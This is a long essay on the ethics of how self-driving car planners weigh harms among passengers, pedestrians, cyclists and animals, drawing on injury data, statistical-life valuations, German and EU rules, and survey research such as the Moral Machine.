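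Ranking harms by money gives yet another order. *Potential Damages in Heavy Truck Crashes* (Miller, 2013) reports that American juries awarded an average of $3.6 million for a wrongful death in 2004–2010, while plaintiffs' plans for lifelong care after brain and spinal injuries could reach $6–9 million or more. These plans are claims for the worst cases, and the figures are old. Still, a company that measured harm by its expected legal bill might build a car that would kill someone rather than paralyse her. The MAIS shares are a better starting point, although they also give an odd result, since two critical injuries (2 × 0.593) count for more than one death.

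### Property and the price of a small risk

Geisslinger and colleagues leave property damage out of their harm value because they think personal injury must clearly come first. A designer who wants both on the same scale needs a way to convert between them, usually the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

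The name is misleading, because the figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains. Someone who would pay $1,000 to lower her annual risk of death by one in 10,000 has a value of a statistical life of $10 million, because 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them. At the current figure, avoiding a risk of one in 100,000 is worth $142. The department uses the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income.

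Most of the evidence comes from wages, since employers tend to pay more for dangerous jobs. For its 2013 update, the department reviewed 15 wage studies and averaged the results of nine. It excluded two estimates, of about $22 million and $36 million in 2012 prices, because it found them implausibly high. The result is a reasonable official estimate, but it involves a good deal of judgement.

Using this number in a vehicle differs from using it to evaluate a regulation. The department assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, and warns that this assumption fails for much larger risks. A pedestrian's 8% chance of death in the next second is far outside the range of the wage studies. Those studies also concern people who accept a risk to themselves in return for money, whereas a pedestrian endangered to protect a car's bodywork receives none of the money the owner saves.

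At the official figure of $14.2 million per death, wrecking a $100,000 car counts the same as a 0.7% risk of death. On the German curve, a pedestrian hit at about 22 km/h faces that risk. A planner that counted only deaths and dollars would therefore hit a pedestrian at 20 km/h to avoid wrecking the parked car. Counting injuries as well would lower that speed but not remove the problem. German and European law clearly rule this choice out because they put human life first. The rule itself would have to specify whether that priority should hold even for a one-in-a-billion risk of death, which is worth 1.4 cents at the official figure.

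The figure seems more useful for checking a planner than for steering a car. Suppose engineers find that their planner's cost terms allow an extra one-in-ten-million risk of death to save a passenger one minute. At $14.2 million per death, this values the minute at $1.42, or $85 an hour. If passengers would pay only $20 an hour to arrive sooner, the planner is taking too much risk for speed. The US Coast Guard likewise reminds its economists that such figures should not be the only basis for deciding whether a regulation is justified.

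### The cat on 16th Street

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop on 16th Street. According to Mission Local's *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat Mission bodega cat* (2025), Waymo said the car had stopped to pick up passengers and the cat darted under it as it pulled away. But two witnesses told the news site that the cat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before walking underneath, and that the right rear tyre then ran over it.

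The lesson of this case depends on which account is true. If the cat was in plain view, the car could have waited a few seconds at almost no risk to anyone, and even a very low value for a cat's life would justify that. If the cat darted under the car, no value placed on its life would have helped unless the car could detect it there. The car did not have to choose between the cat and a person in either account.

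A car that is already moving can face such a choice. Suppose a cat runs into the road, only hard braking will save it, and another car is close behind. Assume braking adds a 1% chance of a rear-end collision, and that the collision would cause a minor injury in 20% of cases and a death in 0.1%. With the MAIS shares, the added harm is 0.01 × (0.2 × 0.003 + 0.001), or 16 millionths of a death. A designer who programs the car to brake values the cat's life at no less than that. These probabilities are invented, and a real planner would need measured ones.

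If the fleet braked like this a million times, it would save a million cats, but there would be 10 human deaths and 2,000 minor injuries. Many people who would brake for a cat without thinking might hesitate at that trade-off. The car can often avoid it, though. Hard braking adds no rear-end risk when nobody is behind, and when another car is close behind, the self-driving car can often brake less sharply and still give the cat time to escape. A sensible rule would therefore depend on the gap behind the car as much as on the value of the animal.

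That value is hard to set, because people disagree about whose loss it should measure. A replacement price would make most cats nearly worthless. The owner's grief would give a much higher figure, and so would the neighbourhood's in this case. KQED's *San Francisco supervisor calls for robotaxi reform after Waymo kills neighborhood cat* (2025) reports that Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, responded by calling for counties to be allowed to vote on whether robotaxis may operate. But a car can't identify a famous cat, and a stray suffers as much from a broken spine as a pet does. Basing the weight on the animal's own suffering seems most defensible, although there is no agreed way to convert that suffering into human risk. The question matters less for large animals such as deer, because hitting one endangers the people in the car.

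### When an estimate is wrong

All these numbers depend on estimates the car makes in a fraction of a second. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h at night when a pedestrian steps out. It can brake in its lane or brake and swerve into a tree, which it would hit at 40 km/h. For a three-year-old car and a trunk 40 cm thick, the model in *Factors related to severe single-vehicle tree crashes* gives the passenger a 4.1% risk of death. The model has no category milder than a slight injury, so this figure is probably too high.

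If the brakes take hold 5 m before the pedestrian and slow the car at 8 m/s², it hits her at 38 km/h. On the German curve, her risk of death is 3.0%, so a planner that gives both people the same weight stays in its lane. If she is actually 2 m closer than the car estimates, it hits her at 43 km/h and her risk is 4.7%. With the correct distance, the same planner would have swerved into the tree, so a 2 m perception error can change who bears the risk even when the weights stay the same.

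The curves also contain errors. Investigators often calculate impact speed from the length of the brake marks and the estimated braking force. Rosén and Sander calculate that typical errors of 10% in each lead to a 7% error in the speed, and they think errors in the German data average about 15%. Random errors flatten the curve, so the true risk probably rises more steeply with speed than the published curve shows. A consistent error in one direction would shift the whole curve.

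Mistakes about what an object is can matter even more. After KitKat's death, the shop owner told KQED that it "could have been a child in front". Suppose a car detects a small shape 20 m ahead and gives it a 98% chance of being a cat and a 2% chance of being a crouching child. A planner that uses only the most likely label treats the shape as a cat, and might not brake if another car is close behind. A planner that uses both probabilities also counts the possible harm to a child. If the car would hit the child at 30 km/h without braking, and the adult curve is roughly right for children, the expected harm of not braking is 0.02 × 0.015, or 300 millionths of a death. That is almost 20 times the harm from braking in the earlier example, even if harm to the cat counts for nothing.

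With these figures, the car should brake whenever the chance of a child is above about 0.1%. In practice, the value of a cat's life may matter less than how well the car can rule out a person. Low probabilities also have to be accurate. If the perception system reports a 0.05% chance of a child when the real chance is 2%, the car will not brake, even if the planner weighs the harms correctly.

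## Decide whose lives count and for how much

Even if a car could estimate every harm correctly, someone would still have to decide how to compare one person's harm with another's. In the example of the pedestrian at night, staying in the lane gave her a 3.0% risk of death, and swerving into the tree gave the passenger a 4.1% risk. If the two risks count equally, the car stays in its lane. If hers counts 1.4 times as much, its weighted value is 4.2%, which is higher than the passenger's 4.1%, so the car swerves.

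### Passengers and people outside

In October 2016, Car and Driver published an interview with Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that von Hugo said the company's future self-driving cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. He argued that if one person can definitely be saved, the car should at least save that person, and that this should be "the one in the car."

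The company soon backed away from this. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces a statement in which Daimler, the parent company, said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. Daimler also said that it had never decided in favour of occupants, that favouring one person over another was illegal in Germany, and that the magazine had misquoted its manager. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* has the same quotation and attributes the policy to Mercedes safety executives. That makes an outright misquotation less likely, although both magazines may have left something out. Daimler promised the highest possible safety for all road users but gave no replacement rule for deciding whether a car should hit the tree.

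Von Hugo is partly right about certainty, because a car can detect where its passengers are sitting and whether they are wearing belts, whereas a pedestrian might jump clear. But the estimate of the pedestrian's risk should already account for that chance. If she has a 30% chance of jumping clear, her risk falls from 3.0% to 2.1%, and giving her a lower weight as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

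A better argument for giving passengers priority rests on the relationship between a maker and its customer. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that a passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf and expect it to show some of the partiality she would show to herself and her family. Few people would condemn a mother who swerved away from a lorry to save the children in the back seat, even if this put a stranger at slightly more risk. Giving passengers priority could also save lives overall. If people refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, they will go on driving themselves, and if automated cars are much safer, this could lead to more deaths, including among pedestrians, than the priority would. The strength of this argument depends on how many buyers would really refuse.

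The opposing argument is that people who create a risk should bear it. The passenger benefits from the journey and can find out the car's rule before getting in, while the pedestrian faces the danger without any benefit and cannot opt out. The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) includes this idea in its rule against sacrificing people who had no part in creating a risk. The argument applies very well to someone standing on the pavement, but less well to the van driver, who creates about as much danger as the car does. It also seems harsh on a child in the back seat who never chose the trip.

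The argument from risk creation still seems stronger. A bodyguard may step in front of his client but may not pull a stranger in front of him. Similarly, a carmaker can protect its passengers with belts, airbags, a strong cabin and early braking without moving the danger to someone else. German and EU law already forbid giving people outside the car lower priority than its occupants in an emergency, so in practice the designer has to decide whether people outside should count equally or for more.

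### Whether two lives outweigh one

If Kohler's driver, who could no longer stop, had three people ahead of him and one to the left, the argument for steering left would be that every life matters equally, so three deaths are worse than one. The argument against it is that none of the three would lose more than the one person would. In contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an objection to a rule must be based on how the rule affects a single person, so the three cannot combine their objections. Evans and colleagues adopt this restriction in their method.

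The Ethics Commission also doubted that a programmer may do what a court might excuse in a driver. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find him not to blame because of the circumstances. Panic might be one such circumstance, but a programmer with months to think can hardly claim it. The commission thought that courts' judgements about blame, made after the event, could not readily be turned into instructions written in advance.

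The commission's case for general programming to reduce injuries relied partly on the programmer not knowing who the victims will be. But someone who programs a car to steer towards one person to save three doesn't know who the victim will be either. Not knowing the victims therefore can't be enough to distinguish general programming to reduce injuries from sacrificing an identified person. The commission's other condition, that the programming must lower everyone's risk equally, does more to distinguish them.

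Few rules about who gets how much space meet that condition. In the cyclist example, passing at 1.2 m instead of 1.3 m lowers the total risk because it cuts the van driver's risk by 8 units and raises the cyclist's by 5. Someone who is sometimes the cyclist and sometimes the van driver gains from this as long as she is the cyclist in fewer than 62% (8/13) of such encounters. Someone who only ever cycles loses every time, so the argument that the rule is in everybody's interest fails for her.

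Lower speeds and better brakes usually raise no such problem, because they make both people safer. A rule that lowers the total by raising some people's risk needs a justification that those people could accept, such as a limit on the increase. Designers have good reason to follow the commission and not let a car steer at someone who was in no danger. They can still let the car choose to hit fewer people when everyone concerned is already in its path.

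Counting people also requires an estimate of how many there are. The car can count pedestrians, at least roughly, but a van with dark windows might contain one person or six. If the planner uses an average of 1.5 people per van, each facing the same risk as the driver, moving out to 1.3 m adds 12 units of risk instead of 8. The cyclist's weight then has to exceed 2.4 before the car moves out, rather than 1.6 when only the driver is counted. Because cyclists mostly ride alone, a planner that counts people will tend to favour those in vehicles over cyclists.

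### When somebody else is at fault

Many people feel that whoever caused a dander should bear it before anyone else does. In the opinion piece *Driverless cars will not be programmed to kill*, Haines (2016) argues that a well-programmed car will not itself speed or get distracted, so the hard part is deciding whom programmers should have to protect when another person is at fault and the car can't save everyone. If a cyclist waits for the green light and a driver runs the red, it seems unfair for the cyclist to suffer for the driver's mistake. Also, if everyone knows that cars will endanger their passengers to protect anyone who steps into the road, some people may step out more carelessly.

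Giving someone's life a lower weight because they broke a traffic rule is a severe penalty for an offence that usually leads to a fine. It can also fall on people who are not to blame. A car that runs a red light may have two sleeping children in the back, or its driver may have had a stroke. A six-year-old who chases a ball across the road breaks the same rule as an adult who is looking at a phone. To excuse the child, the planner would have to estimate age and use it to set a weight, which the ban on personal characteristics is meant to prevent.

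Courts take months to determine fault, with the help of witnesses and lawyers. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second and has to decide using what its sensors have detected so far. Suppose the other person is clearly to blame in 200 out of 1,000 emergencies. A system that recognises 90% of those cases and wrongly blames 10% of the other 800 people would reduce its protection for 260 people, of whom 80 had done nothing wrong. These rates are invented, but an error rate that sounds low still produces many mistakes when most people are innocent.

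A car can take account of responsibility without lowering anyone's weight. It can brake as hard as possible for the person who ran the light, but not move the danger onto someone who was out of the way. Lawlor's rule against swerving has the same effect, and it requires the car to recognise who is standing on the pavement, which is much easier than working out who is to blame. The rule doesn't resolve every case, because braking hard for a careless pedestrian may still injure a shuttle's standing passengers. Equal weights seem the best default in such cases, since any other weights would rest on a guess about blame.

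Fault is still useful for prediction. A driver who has just run a red light may well ignore the next give-way sign, so a self-driving car that sees this should leave him more room.

### People without a vehicle around them

A planner that weights everyone equally already gives cyclists and pedestrians considerable protection, because its harm estimates reflect how easily they are hurt. Giving a cyclist extra weight because she is fragile would therefore count her fragility twice. It would also increase the total harm. In the earlier table, a weight of 2 on the cyclist's risk raised the total from 28 units to 31.

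Giving a cyclist extra weight therefore needs a reason other than fragility. One possible reason is that she poses little danger to others. Another is that today's roads already treat her unfairly. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) develop this second argument in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report by 14 experts for the European Commission. They recommend comparing each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffer far more than their share, regulators could require manufacturers to show how their cars will reduce the disparity, for instance by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space.

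In an invented example, cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on the road and 12% of deaths, so their ratio of harm to exposure is 3. Everyone else, with 96% of the hours and 88% of the deaths, has a ratio of about 0.9. The result depends heavily on the measure of exposure. If cyclists average 15 km/h and everyone else 45 km/h, cyclists cover only about 1.4% of the distance, and their ratio per kilometre is almost 9. The experts use hours as their example, but a manufacturer and a cycling organisation could each find a respectable measure that suits them, so the measure needs to be chosen before the results are known.

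The experts add two limits. First, no category of road user should face more risk from automated cars than from conventional driving. This applies to each new model or software update, so a good fleet average does not make up for a bad model or update. Second, giving one group more protection must not raise the total harm to another group above its current level. If human drivers usually pass at 1.2 m, moving out to 1.3 m doubles the van driver's risk from 8 units to 16. Over 100 million passes a year, that adds 0.8 units of harm to van drivers as a group. Because the limit applies to the group's total, the wider distance is acceptable if the same cars spare van drivers at least that much harm elsewhere, perhaps by braking earlier in queues. In effect, designers may give up some of the safety that automation brings to people in vehicles to protect people outside them, as long as people in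 vehicles are, as a group, no less safe than they are now.

Bonnefon and colleagues say this corrects inequalities that partly result from how people drive now, and deny that it gives greater value to cyclists' safety. Inside a planner, the correction may look exactly like a weight above 1. But unlike a weight that reflects valuing cyclists more, a corrective weight should shrink as the disparity does. Correction seems a better basis for extra protection than a permanent bonus, partly because data can show when it has gone far enough.

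The proposal also covers groups within a category, such as young children and wheelchair users, mainly because their movements may be harder to predict. The experts include these groups only if there is evidence that the car can detect and respond to them accurately and reliably.

### Personal characteristics and their substitutes

A serious argument for letting age count is that a child who dies loses perhaps 70 years of life, while someone of 80 loses perhaps 10. Health economists routinely count years of life when they compare treatments. But if a planner may weigh the years someone has left, the same reasoning applies to illness and disability, and the planner would then give the least protection to people who already have the worst luck. Evans and colleagues add that some societies give special importance to the old and others to the young. The Ethics Commission's ban on using personal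 features rules out both preferences. The heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" appears in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the Technical University of Munich's interview with commission member Christoph Lütge.

Age can still affect a planner's decision after it is removed from the weights. Older people suffer worse injuries at the same speed, so a detailed harm model will estimate more harm for them. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians at the same speed, and the model estimates an 8% chance of serious injury or death for the 30-year-old and 20% for the 75-year-old. A planner with equal weights will hit the 30-year-old every time. If the model used a single injury-risk curve for all adults, both pedestrians would have the same estimate, perhaps 14%, and the planner would choose on some other basis, such as which path allows more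 braking.

It is unclear whether the first planner breaks the ban. Every planner must estimate harm, but this one's estimate depends on physical constitution, which the commission's ban covers. A cautious designer could use detailed estimates to decide how slowly to drive near a frail person, as long as this puts nobody else at more risk, and use the common curve whenever making one person safer would endanger another. In the example, if the car would otherwise hit each pedestrian equally often, using the common curve raises the risk of serious injury or death by 6 percentage points, which is a real loss.

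Evans and colleagues discuss a similar problem from Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider would be hurt less, so a car that minimises harm hits her. That would give riders a reason not to wear helmets. If the car instead spares her because she was careful, it punishes the other rider for not wearing a helmet, which brings back the problems of deciding by fault.

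When a self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, ignoring the helmet seems right even if the only goal is to reduce harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash does 0.4 units of harm to a rider with a helmet and 0.6 to one without. Always hitting the helmeted rider does 0.4 units of harm, while ignoring helmets does 0.5 on average, so targeting the helmeted rider saves 0.1 per dilemma. But suppose this policy also discourages helmet use, and the share of helmeted riders in 1,000 ordinary motorcycle crashes a year falls by one percentage point. Ten more people would then crash without a helmet, which adds 2 units of harm. Cars would have to face 20 such dilemmas a year for the savings to offset that, and real ones are probably much rarer. The same reasoning applies to anything people buy or do to protect themselves.

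Differences in perception can make protection depend on personal characteristics again, even if the system never estimates harm. If it recognises people in wheelchairs half a second later than people on foot, it protects them less, whatever weight it gives their lives. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 m in that half second, which leaves it 7 m less to brake in.

### Ethical Valence Theory

Most planners leave these choices implicit in cost terms. Evans and colleagues designed Ethical Valence Theory to make them explicit without prescribing a particular answer. In the theory, every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, which gets stronger as the likely injury gets worse. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that expresses how acceptable society would find it to protect that person. A moral profile determines how the car combines claims and valences.

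The paper's example ranks six classes of people, from highest to lowest: young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young vehicle passengers, old vehicle passengers, adult pedestrians and adult vehicle passengers. The paper describes two profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest rank unless this puts the car's own passengers at severe risk. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless this puts someone of higher rank at severe risk. Risk counts as severe when the sudden change in speed exceeds 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for people in a frontal crash or 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for a pedestrian.

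They test both profiles on a car with one young passenger and two adults. It can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall.

| Profile | Car travelling at 54 km/h | Car travelling at 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would change the passengers' speed by 14.2 m/s. That is well above the limit, so the altruistic car hits the pedestrian to protect its passengers. Hitting the pedestrian would change the pedestrian's speed by 14.1 m/s, also above the limit, so the egoistic car hits the wall. At 27 km/h, the changes are about 6 m/s and neither limit applies, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

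The calculation assumes that each manoeuvre has an 80% chance of going as planned and a 10% chance of ending in each neighbouring outcome. Aiming at the pedestrian therefore still exposes the passengers to an expected harm of 2.46 on the authors' scale, which is a tenth of the harm from hitting the oncoming car (8.77) plus a tenth of the harm from hitting the wall (15.80).

The outcome in this example depends heavily on a threshold. The altruistic car hits the wall if doing so would change the passengers' speed by 7.7 m/s, but runs over the pedestrian if the change would be 7.9 m/s. The difference is less than 1 km/h, smaller than many errors in estimating speed. A designer could avoid this abrupt switch by gradually increasing the weight given to the passengers' safety, but would then need to choose a weight for every speed.

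The ranking also has odd results. The theory is meant to stop claims from being added together, but when several people are involved, it puts the group with more high-ranking members first. Age therefore puts the two people in the oncoming car (one young, one old) ahead of the three in the self-driving car (one young, two adults).

German and EU law would not allow that ranking, and the authors acknowledge that the Ethics Commission's rule leaves little beyond broad types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. The profiles would also be hard to reconcile with the law. At 54 km/h, the altruistic car puts its passengers' lives before a pedestrian's, much as von Hugo had proposed. Still, an inspector could find both problems by reading two short tables, whereas most planners can't be checked so easily. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) combine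 the theory with several other decision rules, so a designer who rejects both profiles could keep the claims and replace the rest.

A deeper limitation is that the theory applies only in a dilemma, when every available action would injure someone or break a traffic rule. In all other driving, a separate planner with ordinary performance goals controls the car, so the theory would not help it decide how far to stay from the cyclist. Bonnefon and colleagues treat a dilemma as the extreme case of ordinary risk management. If the car followed the principles of fair risk distribution up to the dilemma and could not reasonably have avoided it, they regard the car's behaviour in the dilemma as acceptable by default. This approach suits the cyclist example much better, and it avoids having to identify exactly when a dilemma begins. But it gives little guidance on what the car should do in a dilemma,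 so designers who follow it still need to check what their ordinary weights produce in extreme cases.

### Decisions to record

Before anyone writes a cost function, the designer should record a decision on each of these points, with the reasons for it:

1. How much a passenger's risk counts against the risk of someone outside, and whether a pedestrian, a cyclist and a van driver all count the same.
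2. Whether the planner counts people, and how many it assumes are in a vehicle it can't see into.
3. Whether the car may ever steer towards someone who was in no danger in order to save a larger number.
4. Whether breaking a traffic rule ever lowers a person's weight. If it does, the record should specify which breaches count, how sure the car must be, and what it does if the person might be a child.
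5. Which groups get extra weight or space for a reason other than fragility, and at what point the extra protection ends.
6. How the designer measures exposure, by hours or by distance, and what level of harm under human driving serves as the baseline for each group.
7. Which facts about a person the car may use to predict movement, which it may use to estimate harm, and which it must ignore when one person's safety comes at another's expense. Age, disability and helmets each need an entry.
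8. How much later the car may recognise one group of people than another before the designer treats the delay as a defect.
9. Whether the same weights apply in ordinary driving and in emergencies, and what the car does just below and just above any threshold that changes them.

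## Decide who sets the rule and what surveys can tell them

A designer can record a decision on each of those nine points but may not be the right person to make it. Weighing a passenger's risk against a cyclist's, for example, affects two people who don't work for the manufacturer. The owner, the manufacturer and the regulator each have some claim to make the decision, and each can cite public opinion in support. Psychologists have measured that opinion in several large experiments, but their results depend considerably on how they asked the question.

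### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans, who earned 25 cents each. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and in the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved when it would save just one.

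The researchers then asked whether people would buy such cars. The 259 people in the third survey still tended to call the sacrifice moral when they imagined a family member in the car with them. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others to have, and 33 as a car to buy themselves.

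Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people's cars to minimise deaths but is tempted to ride in one that doesn't. Governments often solve such problems by making the cooperative choice compulsory, but participants disliked that too. In the fifth survey (376 people), average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

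These answers came from paid volunteers when almost nobody had ridden in a self-driving car, and every scenario presented the deaths as certain. Many people would also hesitate to buy an ordinary car if they were first shown a crash in which it would kill them. The gap between approving and buying is probably real, but the surveys can't show how large it would be among people actually shopping for a car.

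### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used a game-like website to collect 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 unavoidable accidents and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one accident, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

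The scenarios varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- people crossing legally or illegally
- fit or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status

Because several factors changed at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor averaged over all the others. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, roughly a 75:25 split. Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were comparably strong. The preference for sparing people crossing legally was moderate, and the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak.

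Awad and his co-authors also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America, France and French overseas territories. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were also more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. But the visitors chose to take part, and some countries had barely 100 respondents, so a manufacturer should be wary of assuming that a cluster's answers represent the views of people in those countries.

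A planner couldn't use any of these numbers as a weight. If a car gives a child's risk a weight of 1.01 and an adult's a weight of 1, it spares the child every time all else is equal, just as it would if the child's risk had a weight of 10. So a 75:25 split between young and old could mean that most people want age only to break ties, or that they want one child to count for several pensioners.

### An answer that was missing

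Moral Machine respondents had to choose one of two outcomes and had no option to treat people equally. Someone who thought a car should ignore age could try to ignore it in every choice, but had no way to say so.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. The first group had to choose whom a car should save, for example men or women, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The second group could also choose to treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of the second group chose to treat them equally. In another of their surveys, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that ignored personal features such as age, gender and status to one that used them.

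In a reply printed with the article, Awad and his colleagues objected that the first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second survey of 843 people, where the third answer said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

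The reply also included new data from the Moral Machine. After making their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint of each slider meaning equal treatment. The table compares the three formats.

| Factor | Moral Machine scenarios | Bigman and Gray's first survey, with equal treatment allowed | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
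| Number of lives | Strongly favour more | Favour more | Strongly favour more |
| Age | Strongly favour the young | Equal (about 80%) | Strongly favour the young |
| Obeying the law | Favour the lawful | Equal | Strongly favour the lawful |
| Social status | Favour higher status | Equal | Equal |
| Fitness | Weakly favour the fit | Equal | Equal |
| Gender | Weakly favour women | Equal (97.9%) | Equal |

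Each format builds in an assumption. A forced choice records a slight preference and a firm conviction as the same answer. A three-way question presents equality as an attractive principle without mentioning the harm it might cause in a particular crash. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, so visitors who wanted to seem consistent had a reason to leave them nearby.

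The preference for saving more lives is the only one in the table that holds in every format. People steering a virtual car also made largely utilitarian choices, according to *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017). The evidence on age is too inconsistent for a designer to claim that the public wants cars to favour children. European designers could not act on such a claim anyway, since the law forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. But Awad and his colleagues warn that lawmakers who refuse to give children special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

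### Small risks instead of certain deaths

Designers face few choices like the ones on the website. *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) argues that the relevant question is whether a car should minimise the probability of an accident or balance that probability against the accident's severity. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) brings together several experiments on this question, including one close to the cyclist example.

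In that experiment, a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 small steps. Moving the car towards one road user made a collision with that one more likely. Keeping the car exactly in the middle gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and moved it further as the difference in numbers grew. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left it in the middle. They made the same choice when they imagined themselves as the passenger, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. To check that they had not misunderstood this risk, the researchers ran a follow-up survey of 108 people, 92% of whom knew that the middle was safest for the passenger.

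The German experiment doesn't show that the social dilemma disappears, because participants said where the car should drive, not which car they would buy. The Americans also approved of sacrificing themselves when asked about morality, and changed their answer only when asked about a purchase. People may well accept a small risk more easily than certain death, but to show that this removes the dilemma, researchers would have to ask them to choose or pay for a car.

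The results for cyclists are less encouraging. With one person in the car on the left and a cyclist on the right, people gave the cyclist only slightly more room than they gave a car with one occupant, and the difference could have been due to chance. The more people there were in the car on the left, the closer participants moved to the cyclist. Every collision in this experiment was fatal, so participants had no reason to consider how easily a cyclist is hurt. A designer who copied their preferences directly into a planner would therefore leave out the cyclist's vulnerability, which matters most when passing a bicycle.

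*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the work to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. The great majority in each country again departed from minimising the probability of an accident alone, and preferences were strikingly similar across cultures. The Moral Machine had found much larger differences between regions. This may be because its scenarios showed who was old, rich or fit, and cultures disagree more about such things than about how to share small risks. If so, a manufacturer might need fewer national versions of its passing distances than the Moral Machine results suggest.

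### Whether a majority can justify a rule

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether the majority should get its way. Krügel reviews the main objections. John Harris argues that gut reactions to short scenarios are a poor basis for decisions about life and death. Nyholm objects that surveys collect preferences, whereas ethics requires examining the arguments for them. Björn Lundgren points out that preferences can be racist. Others note that people will probably change their minds once they have lived with self-driving cars.

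Bigman and Gray make Lundgren's point with a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between sparing black and white pedestrians, their combined answers might have shown a racial bias. Hardly anyone would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race, or that manufacturers should build such cars if it did.

Majorities can also choose unfair rules without being prejudiced. Suppose nine in ten voters only drive and the tenth only cycles. A rule for passing cyclists that cuts each driver's risk by 1 unit and raises each cyclist's by 10 would win a vote by a wide margin, even though it increases total risk. Surveys can favor such a rule too, because they count everyone's answer equally, however much each person has at stake.

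One reason to ask people is that they bear the risks. Krügel thinks those who take part in traffic should have a say in how its risks are shared. Awad and his colleagues also stress a practical reason. If people reject the rule, they may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and then the rule will protect nobody.

Both sides seem right about different uses of a survey. Public preferences are good evidence of what people will put up with and which decisions need explaining. They can also help choose between rules that are all acceptable on other grounds, such as passing distances that keep everyone's risk below a reasonable limit. But they can't justify discriminating against someone or concentrating risk on a small group.

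### Letting the owner choose

If people disagree, one answer is to let each of them decide. In 2017 the legal scholar Giuseppe Contissa and two colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" for self-driving cars. The passenger could set it anywhere from putting other people first to putting the passengers first, with treating everyone equally in the middle. The passenger would bear the burden of choosing, and the manufacturer would only have to make sure the car carried out the choice.

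The proposal respects moral disagreement and makes the priority visible, unlike a weight hidden in a cost function. It also raises the question, which Bonnefon and his co-authors left open, of whether a buyer who knowingly picks a setting is to blame for what the car then does.

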